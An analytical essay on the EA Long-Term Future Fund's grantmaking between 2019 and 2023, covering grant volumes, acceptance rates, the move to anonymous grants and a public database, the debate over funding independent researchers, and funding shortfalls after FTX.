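The evidence on whether the LTFF later met its targets is indirect. The March 2021 round may have finished on time. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) gives 2 April as the payout date, the same date EA Funds had promised decisions. But these dates are not very reliable, as the July 2021 report gives one payout date in July and another in October. The problems were clearer in later years. Applications had roughly quadrupled by the year to March 2023, according to abergal, and Watine wrote in 2026 that some applicants had waited too long. The targets therefore slipped for some people, but these accounts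 do not show how many, or by how much.

EA Funds surveyed applicants in 2020, before it abolished rounds. Dalton reported an average overall satisfaction of 8.3 out of 10 among 26 grantseekers, and 9.4 among the 14 who had received grants. The other 12 must therefore have averaged about 7.0, which is respectable given that most of them did not get what they had asked for.

But the average score was probably higher than it would have been across all applicants, because more than half of the respondents had been successful. In the November 2020 round, the LTFF funded ten of 114 applications. If the survey had included successful and unsuccessful applicants in that proportion, and each group's average score had stayed the same, the overall average would have been about 7.2. The survey also covered more than one fund, and 12 people are too few to say much about how rejected applicants felt.

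### From named reports to a database

Until November 2020 the LTFF published the name of everyone it funded. Its reports were unusually frank. In September 2020, for instance, Habryka explained his doubts about a $75,000 grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, and estimated a chance of around 20% that he would change his mind about similar grants. The report also noted that Gleave, a student there, had stayed out of the discussion and the vote.

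In November 2020 the LTFF made its first anonymous grant, of up to $40,000, to a PhD student in AI safety whose university pay was too low to cover a new laptop. Gleave acknowledged that anonymity made it harder for donors to hold the fund to account. The managers therefore asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with no role at the fund, to review the grant, and he found it clearly good enough. EA Funds made anonymity an official option in February 2021 but did not promise an outside review each time. Applicants could ask for an anonymised report, although the fund might then offer them only a public grant, or no grant. If they asked for no report at all, the fund would refer strong applications to private donors.

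Bergal and Vollmer made public reports fully optional on 13 November 2021. They wrote in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (posted as abergal and Jonas_, 2021) that declining a report would very rarely affect an individual's or new organisation's chances of funding, but might slightly reduce an established organisation's chances. If the funds were uncomfortable using their own money for a private grant, they might ask to forward the application to other donors.

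Bergal explained in the comments that several people had told her they were not applying because they did not want a public report. They might, for example, worry about future job prospects or need money for mental health support. She wanted the LTFF to be a good default source of money for individuals and new organisations, and thought funding more people was worth the loss of transparency.

DevonFritz, a commenter, proposed, as a compromise, that EA Funds publish totals by type of grant without naming anyone. He doubted that paying for individuals' mental health support was among the best ways to improve the long-term future, and wanted to know whether his donations were used for it. Bergal liked the idea but thought grantees should be able to opt out of even broad categories. This didn't answer the main objection, that donors can respect grantees' privacy and still want to know what kind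 of work their money supports.

In April 2022 another donor feared that money might disappear into "mysterious black holes". Parikh, who had just taken over EA Funds, replied that it referred private grants to private funders, so donors' money did not go to projects they could learn little or nothing about. He added that EA Funds mostly suited donors who were happy to rely on its managers' judgement, and that others might do better to donate elsewhere.

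The first part of this answer did not quite match the policy. The funds could pay for private grants themselves and would refer only those they were uncomfortable with. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2022) reported in *Long-Term Future Fund* that two of the fund's 34 grantees in the second half of 2021 had asked for no public report. They separately listed two grants, worth $110,000, that had been referred to private funders. Private grants were few at that point, but the fund paid for some of them itself.

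RobertJones challenged the second part in August 2022. He pointed out that Giving What We Can was recommending EA Funds to "most people", and that most people could not judge whether individual fund managers deserved their trust. Linchuan Zhang agreed that there seemed to be a mismatch in communication. After FTX collapsed that November, a commenter asked twice whether EA Funds now understood why people hesitated to donate to funds that did not disclose all their grants. Parikh's reply came seven months before the collapse, so it does not answer that question. The collapse made trust in well-connected people a much weaker argument for secrecy, though it did not show that the LTFF had misused money.

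Public reports were also very late. The LTFF published its July 2021 report in January 2022, and its report for the rest of 2021 in August 2022. In late 2021 a donor noticed that the LTFF's web page showed a balance of about $2.5 million and wondered whether the fund had stopped making grants. Vollmer replied that the LTFF and the EAIF had made dozens of grants since their last published reports, and had recently received large amounts of money. He confirmed that the payout totals on the page left out grants not yet reported, but said the balance took them into account. He planned to make the balance less prominent because people often read too much into it.

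Vollmer had listed a grants database as a possible project for 2021. EA Funds launched one in October 2022, after he had left, and Parikh announced it in *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database* (calebp, 2022). For each public grant, it lists the fund, the recipient, the amount and a short description. Parikh thought the old reports had been excellent, but he wanted managers to spend their time evaluating grants instead of writing reports. He hoped to add most grants soon after payment, and suggested that managers might explain a few favourites each month.

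The database was a clear improvement for applicants, who could quickly see what sort of project the funds supported. Donors got information faster but lost most of the reasoning behind the grants. In the July 2021 report, Evan Hubinger had called a $100,000 grant for a PhD "quite marginal" and explained why it might be a mistake. A database entry with a name and an amount leaves out such explanations. Parikh had told donors that EA Funds suited people who trusted its managers' judgement, and the written reports had been the best public evidence of that judgement.

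## How much the fund granted and what limited it

The LTFF granted about $1.4 million in 2020 and $4.7 million in 2021. In the table below, the grants and dollar amounts up to 2021 come from the fund's payout reports, and most of the application counts come from Bergal.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Total | Average grant | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 91 | 21 | $875,150 | $41,700 | 23% |
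| All of 2020 | 211 | 36 | $1,387,550 | $38,500 | 17% |
| November 2020 alone | 114 | 11 (10 in the round) | $505,000 | $45,900 | 9% |
| Spring 2021 | 129 | 27 (25 in the round) | $1,650,795 | $61,100 | 19% |
| July 2021 | Not published | 18 | $982,469 | $54,600 | Unknown |
| Late 2021 | Not published | 34 | $2,081,577 | $61,200 | 54% after desk rejections |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | About $9.1 million | $34,600 | 30% |

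The reports do not correspond exactly to the grant rounds. The spring 2021 report covers all grants since November 2020, including two made outside the round, so the 19% figure is based only on the other 25. In the late 2021 report, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues give the period as August to December in one line and July to December in another. The 2020 total combines $488,350 from the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), $394,200 that EA Funds reported in September, and $505,000 from the fund's *November 2020* (2020). In 2023, abergal counted 34 grants for 2020, worth about $1.3 million.

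In March 2021, abergal mistakenly wrote that the fund had made 13 grants in its April 2019 round, or 14% of applications. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grantees for the same total of $875,150. The 13 may belong to the next round, since the fund's *August 2019* (2019) gives that number of grantees. abergal thought that the fund was about to accept a slightly larger share of applications than in April 2019, but it accepted a slightly smaller one.

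### What the money paid for

Fifteen of the 27 grants in the spring 2021 report, worth $1.03 million or 62% of the total, went to work on AI risk. Four of the 15 were for AI forecasting, strategy or economics. The other 11 were for technical AI safety, including training and a podcast, and made up 46% of the total. Five grants, worth about $204,000, went to work on pandemics.

The managers were most enthusiastic about a fairly small grant of $35,000 to John Wentworth, an independent researcher, to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is roughly that different intelligent systems will arrive at the same high-level concepts. According to EA Funds, four of the six managers gave the grant the maximum score.

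David Krueger received $200,000 for students and computing at a new AI safety lab in Cambridge. Gleave, who wrote up the grant, knew of only one academic lab with a critical mass of people in technical AI safety. He estimated that studying at such a lab would save students six months to a year that they would otherwise spend reading and clarifying their ideas after graduating. He also hoped the lab would attract AI researchers with no connection to effective altruism. Krueger could spend the money as he liked, so it might support a student the LTFF would have turned down, but Gleave thought Krueger had good reason to choose well.

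The largest grant, $250,000, paid for Amon Elders's PhD. Gleave was often reluctant to fund PhDs, because strong candidates can usually find money elsewhere and those who come to the LTFF are disproportionately people other funders have rejected. Gleave was less worried about this with Elders, who had offers from five PhD programmes and was ineligible for most of the usual funding in Britain after Brexit.

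Gleave estimated the cost of extra research time when he explained a $41,869 grant to an anonymous PhD student in Oxford. He estimated that spending $20,000 a year on things like a cleaner and office equipment would add two to eight productive hours a week, at $50 to $200 an hour. For a typical junior AI safety researcher, he would be very excited to pay $50 an hour, weakly in favour of paying $100 and inclined to refuse at $200. By his estimate, the grant could therefore be excellent or one he would probably reject, although he said a strong track record could raise these hourly limits fourfold.

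### Applications, money and time

In November 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund received three times as many applications as in the previous round. It reported that the number of good ones, judging by the managers' average scores, had doubled, and credited outreach through 80,000 Hours' job board and newsletter. A few weeks later, Dalton wrote that strong applications to EA Funds seemed to be increasing more slowly than the total, "if at all". The reported doubling is slower growth than the tripling of all applications, but it is harder to reconcile with "if at all". The number of grants gives Dalton's view some support, since the November report lists 11, compared with 12 in September, although both totals include grants made outside the ordinary rounds.

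Vollmer was more pessimistic about the wider field in March 2021. In the comments on *EA Funds is more flexible than you might think*, his list of grants that people wrongly thought impossible, he argued that effective altruism lacked specific kinds of talent and management capacity. He thought that funders of longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-term future, therefore struggled to spend money usefully.

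Weeks later, Bergal announced that the LTFF needed more money. It was about to approve $1.5–2 million in grants, which would use up most of its balance. She now thought it could spend $4–8 million that year without lowering its standards, up from her earlier guess of $2 million. The year's total was $4.7 million, within her new range. Bergal and Vollmer could both be right, because he was describing a whole field that included much larger funders and she was describing one fund that a single good round could nearly empty.

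A commenter, jackmalde, asked Bergal how she knew that standards had not fallen. Bergal acknowledged that the committee had changed and that it now discussed each grant in a separate document, which left one manager feeling less able to keep up with the round. But she said she had followed every grant closely, knew how the old team thought and had sometimes asked its members for advice. She believed the old team would have made similar decisions.

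The acceptance rates give mixed evidence for Bergal's case. The corrected figure for April 2019 supports it, but the comparison with November 2020 does not. Applications rose by 13% between the two rounds, while grants rose from 10 to 25. The fund accepted 26% of the applications that survived desk rejection in spring 2021, and 54% in late 2021. Better applications, a lower bar or harsher desk rejections could explain this increase. Bergal's knowledge of the individual cases is better evidence than these percentages, but nobody outside the fund could check it.

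The growth since April 2019 came more from larger grants than from additional ones. The round had 19% more grants, and the average grant was 55% larger. Bergal said applicants were proposing bigger projects and asking for longer support and noticeably higher salaries. She planned a more standard salary policy for the next round. Vollmer added that EA Funds had promoted the fund much more and encouraged promising people to apply, so applications might have grown faster than they otherwise would have.

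The managers had little time to evaluate applications. If each of the six had worked the minimum of five hours a week during the 26 days between the deadline and the decision date, they would have had a combined 70 minutes or so for each of the 96 applications that survived desk rejection. They may have worked longer, but their time would also have had to cover interviews and references.

Limited time also restricted what the fund could support. In the December 2020 Q&A, *Long-Term Future Fund*, Habryka said that the managers could not evaluate an organisation well enough to justify giving it $1 million, or even $500,000, a year. Three organisations at $500,000 each would also have taken almost the whole budget. Gleave thought the fund could grow into making grants of this size, and said there were people he would be excited to add as managers. The main obstacle was coordinating a larger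 team, so he suggested splitting it in two, with one group for small grants and one for large.

Larger donors eased the shortage of money later in 2021. Bergal and colleagues reported $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and the LTFF received two more large grants at the end of the year. Bergal expected to rely mainly on such donors in future. The managers' time then limited the fund more than money did. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer, so the fund missed its target of deciding most cases within 21 days. By then a single manager was evaluating most applications, with Bergal as a second reader.

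### Should rejected applicants earn money instead?

Using the spring 2021 figures, a commenter called xccf argued that if the fund refuses to pay an applicant a certain hourly wage, it must think an hour of their work is worth less than that wage. An applicant who could earn as much in an ordinary job would then do more good by working there and donating the pay to the fund. This would apply to the roughly 80% of applicants whom the LTFF turned down. If Bergal would be sad to see them give up direct work, xccf argued, then the fund needed more money than she had said.

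The argument holds for deciding how to use a spare hour, but it is weaker for choosing a career. Someone who took a $50,000 job instead of a $50,000 grant would have to cover living expenses from the salary before donating any of it.

abergal answered that the fund had rejected a proposal, and that many of these people could come back with a better one. Some would probably do more good by earning and donating, but she could not tell which from one application. To xccf, this meant that the fund could find many more good grants by discussing other projects with applicants. Bergal replied that small changes to a proposal would rarely be enough, and that suggesting new projects or advising people on their careers would take up a lot of the managers' time. She thought many people could do useful longtermist work if somebody had time to guide them, and did not think the LTFF was well placed to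 do it.

xccf then proposed funding anyone above a certain level of talent and worrying less about the project. Funders who chose the work they expected others to admire would encourage herd behaviour, and even academics, with finished papers in front of them and more time, had rejected research that later won Nobel Prizes. Bergal said the fund already gave talent a lot of weight and had made many grants that at least one manager thought fell below the bar. But she feared that weak research would put capable people off a young field. Her example was cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, which mainstream scientists regard with great scepticism.

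This fear is a reason to be careful about what researchers publish or promote, but it is a less convincing reason to refuse a talented person a few months' salary, since most failed projects attract no attention.

### Active grantmaking and a few large funders

Because good opportunities were scarce, Vollmer concluded that funders should create some themselves, for example by helping to start organisations that could hire people and use large sums well. The LTFF did some of this. Several grants in the spring 2021 round came from approaching particular people, and one went to a project from a fellowship for longtermist entrepreneurs. In June 2021 EA Funds also invited the public to suggest grants, but it expected to follow up only a few.

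His advice that founders ask for generous pay over a short period served a similar purpose, because it gave them some financial security. In the December Q&A, a commenter had worried that people might return to safer jobs at universities or established organisations when such a grant ran out. Gleave replied that the fund renewed grants for people who made strong progress, but with a higher bar than for a first grant. Habryka shared the worry and had no great solution, but he was trying to get better at predicting which projects other funders would support in the long run.

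That depended on there being other funders. A commenter called Peter asked Vollmer whether it was healthy to have so few large funders, since an applicant might have nowhere else to apply if one particular person disliked them. Peter also thought it might be bad for organisations to get more than 80% of their money from one or two sources.

Vollmer thought three to five large donors was probably the best number, compared with one to three at the time, depending on how one counted. Beyond that, he expected the drawbacks of more funders to outweigh the benefits in many cases. Active grantmaking benefits from specialisation and pooled money. When money is plentiful, a harmful project can also go from funder to funder until one approves it, unless the funders share information. Coordination would also save work, since the LTFF and SFF had both approved the same three grants in late 2020. It could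 work as it did for Krueger's grant, where the LTFF paid him at once and SFF agreed to pass on the first $120,000 of anything it decided to give him.

Another commenter pointed out that five donors would be no protection if they all unknowingly relied on the same expert. Bergal replied that the LTFF's managers had different views and trusted different experts, so one person's dislike was less likely to block an application. Vollmer added that the managers seemed aware of the danger of relying on a single adviser. A third commenter cared more about the quality of funders than their number, arguing that a funder was mediocre if an arbitrary dislike could stop a grant, and that many mediocre funders would also support more bad projects.

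Bergal's reassurance depends on the size of the committee. A grant needed an average score of about 2.5, so if one of six voters gave −5, the other five had to average about +4. With only three voters, a single −5 was a veto, because even two perfect scores would leave the average below 2. Managers were supposed to give −5 only to very harmful projects, but a −5 given by honest mistake would have had the same effect. If funders coordinated as Vollmer wanted, one person's mistaken objection could also spread among them.

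### The dispute over independent researchers

When Vollmer opened the fund to applications at any time, he said that great grants were hard to find. In the comments on *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)*, one reader suggested that the difficulty was in finding grants the managers liked. The reader argued that the managers had expressed doubts about independent research, but that an evaluation of past LTFF grants had found that independent researchers did better than organisations.

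Nuño Sempere's evaluation, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), looked at grants from November 2018 and April 2019, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each one and judged the outcome largely by himself. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
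|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which he found intuitively disappointing but thought might be about right for a fund that takes risks. His table shows a higher rate, with 11 of the 23 grants (48%) meeting or exceeding expectations. He had too little information to judge another six, and if all of them had done as well, the share would have been 74%. Some grantees he followed up had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

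One of the successes was Rob Miles's YouTube channel, which had received $39,000. Its average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, although Sempere noted that the channel's value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change. He judged a community centre in Moscow to have been as successful as expected, based mainly on its organiser's own account.

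The evaluation gives the reader's argument little support. Sempere's table does not separate individuals from organisations, and the pattern he emphasised was that people did better when they had already done similar work. The sample is also small, and the fund had changed a lot since 2018. Sempere had some ties to the fund. The LTFF had given him $41,337 in November 2020, partly for work with Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the evaluation and became a guest manager. Still, the fund had not done such an evaluation itself, and some of its managers found his private notes on each grant useful.

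Habryka rejected the description of his views. He knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many independent researchers. Gleave had written only that he set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research, because it is hard to be productive alone. Habryka thought such research would produce good work but would trap some people, wasting their talent and making them miserable.

The reader replied that graduate school could do the same and lasted five to ten times as long, so the fund should be that much more hesitant to pay for it. One of the managers thought the fund supported far fewer people through graduate school than through independent research, but had not counted. That may be true of the number of people, but the largest grant in the spring report was for a PhD and was seven times the size of Wentworth's. The reader also suggested telling independent researchers that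 they could stop at any time and return the rest of the money, which the manager thought the fund had already done a few times.

Vollmer conceded that the reader's wording was slightly more accurate than his own, but thought most grantmakers would also struggle to find good uses for the money. He believed the LTFF's highest-rated grant ever had gone to an independent researcher. As he understood it, the managers wanted to avoid funding people to work alone when they might do much better in an organisation.

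The reader considered this paternalistic, arguing that applicants know their own psychology, their research and their chances of fitting into an organisation far better than a busy grantmaker does. The reader added that grantmakers can easily overrate their own judgment because they get poor feedback and a lot of deference.

A fund has to judge whether a project is worth its cost, even if the applicant disagrees. It is harder to defend refusing a worthwhile project because the applicant ought to have a job, especially if no job is available. In December 2020 a commenter noted that even entry-level positions in AI safety were so competitive that failing to get one was weak evidence about a person's ability. Bergal agreed, and gave this as one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Gleave largely agreed, but preferred to help organisations grow faster.

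### Vollmer's funding forecast

In March 2021 Vollmer wrote that the number of careful long-term funders was still low but had been growing. Extrapolating from that growth, he thought it plausible that funding in effective altruism would be "excellent in the years to come".

Vollmer was right for about 20 months. EA Funds reported that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made around 250 grants worth about $10 million in 2022, roughly seven times the total for 2020. After FTX collapsed that November, more people applied to the LTFF, and each decision became harder because applicants had fewer alternatives. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a longtermist research group, cut its budget for 2023 by 30% after a sudden shortfall, and its staff took voluntary pay cuts.

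Linch and calebp said that by August 2023 the LTFF had an unexpectedly large funding shortage. It wanted $6.2 million for the next six months and expected only $2.1 million, even with Open Philanthropy's matching offer. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the AI safety projects he had examined, far more than the fund could afford. Within about two weeks of its appeal for money, the fund had secured around $3.3 million, including the match, and Linchuan Zhang no longer considered it very short of money for that period.

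Vollmer had extrapolated from the number of funders, which was a poor measure of how secure their money was. FTX's collapse strengthened the case for more large donors, which Vollmer had wanted. It also showed that Peter was right to worry about organisations that depended on one or two sources of funding. In 2022 the EAIF received 84% of its money from Open Philanthropy.
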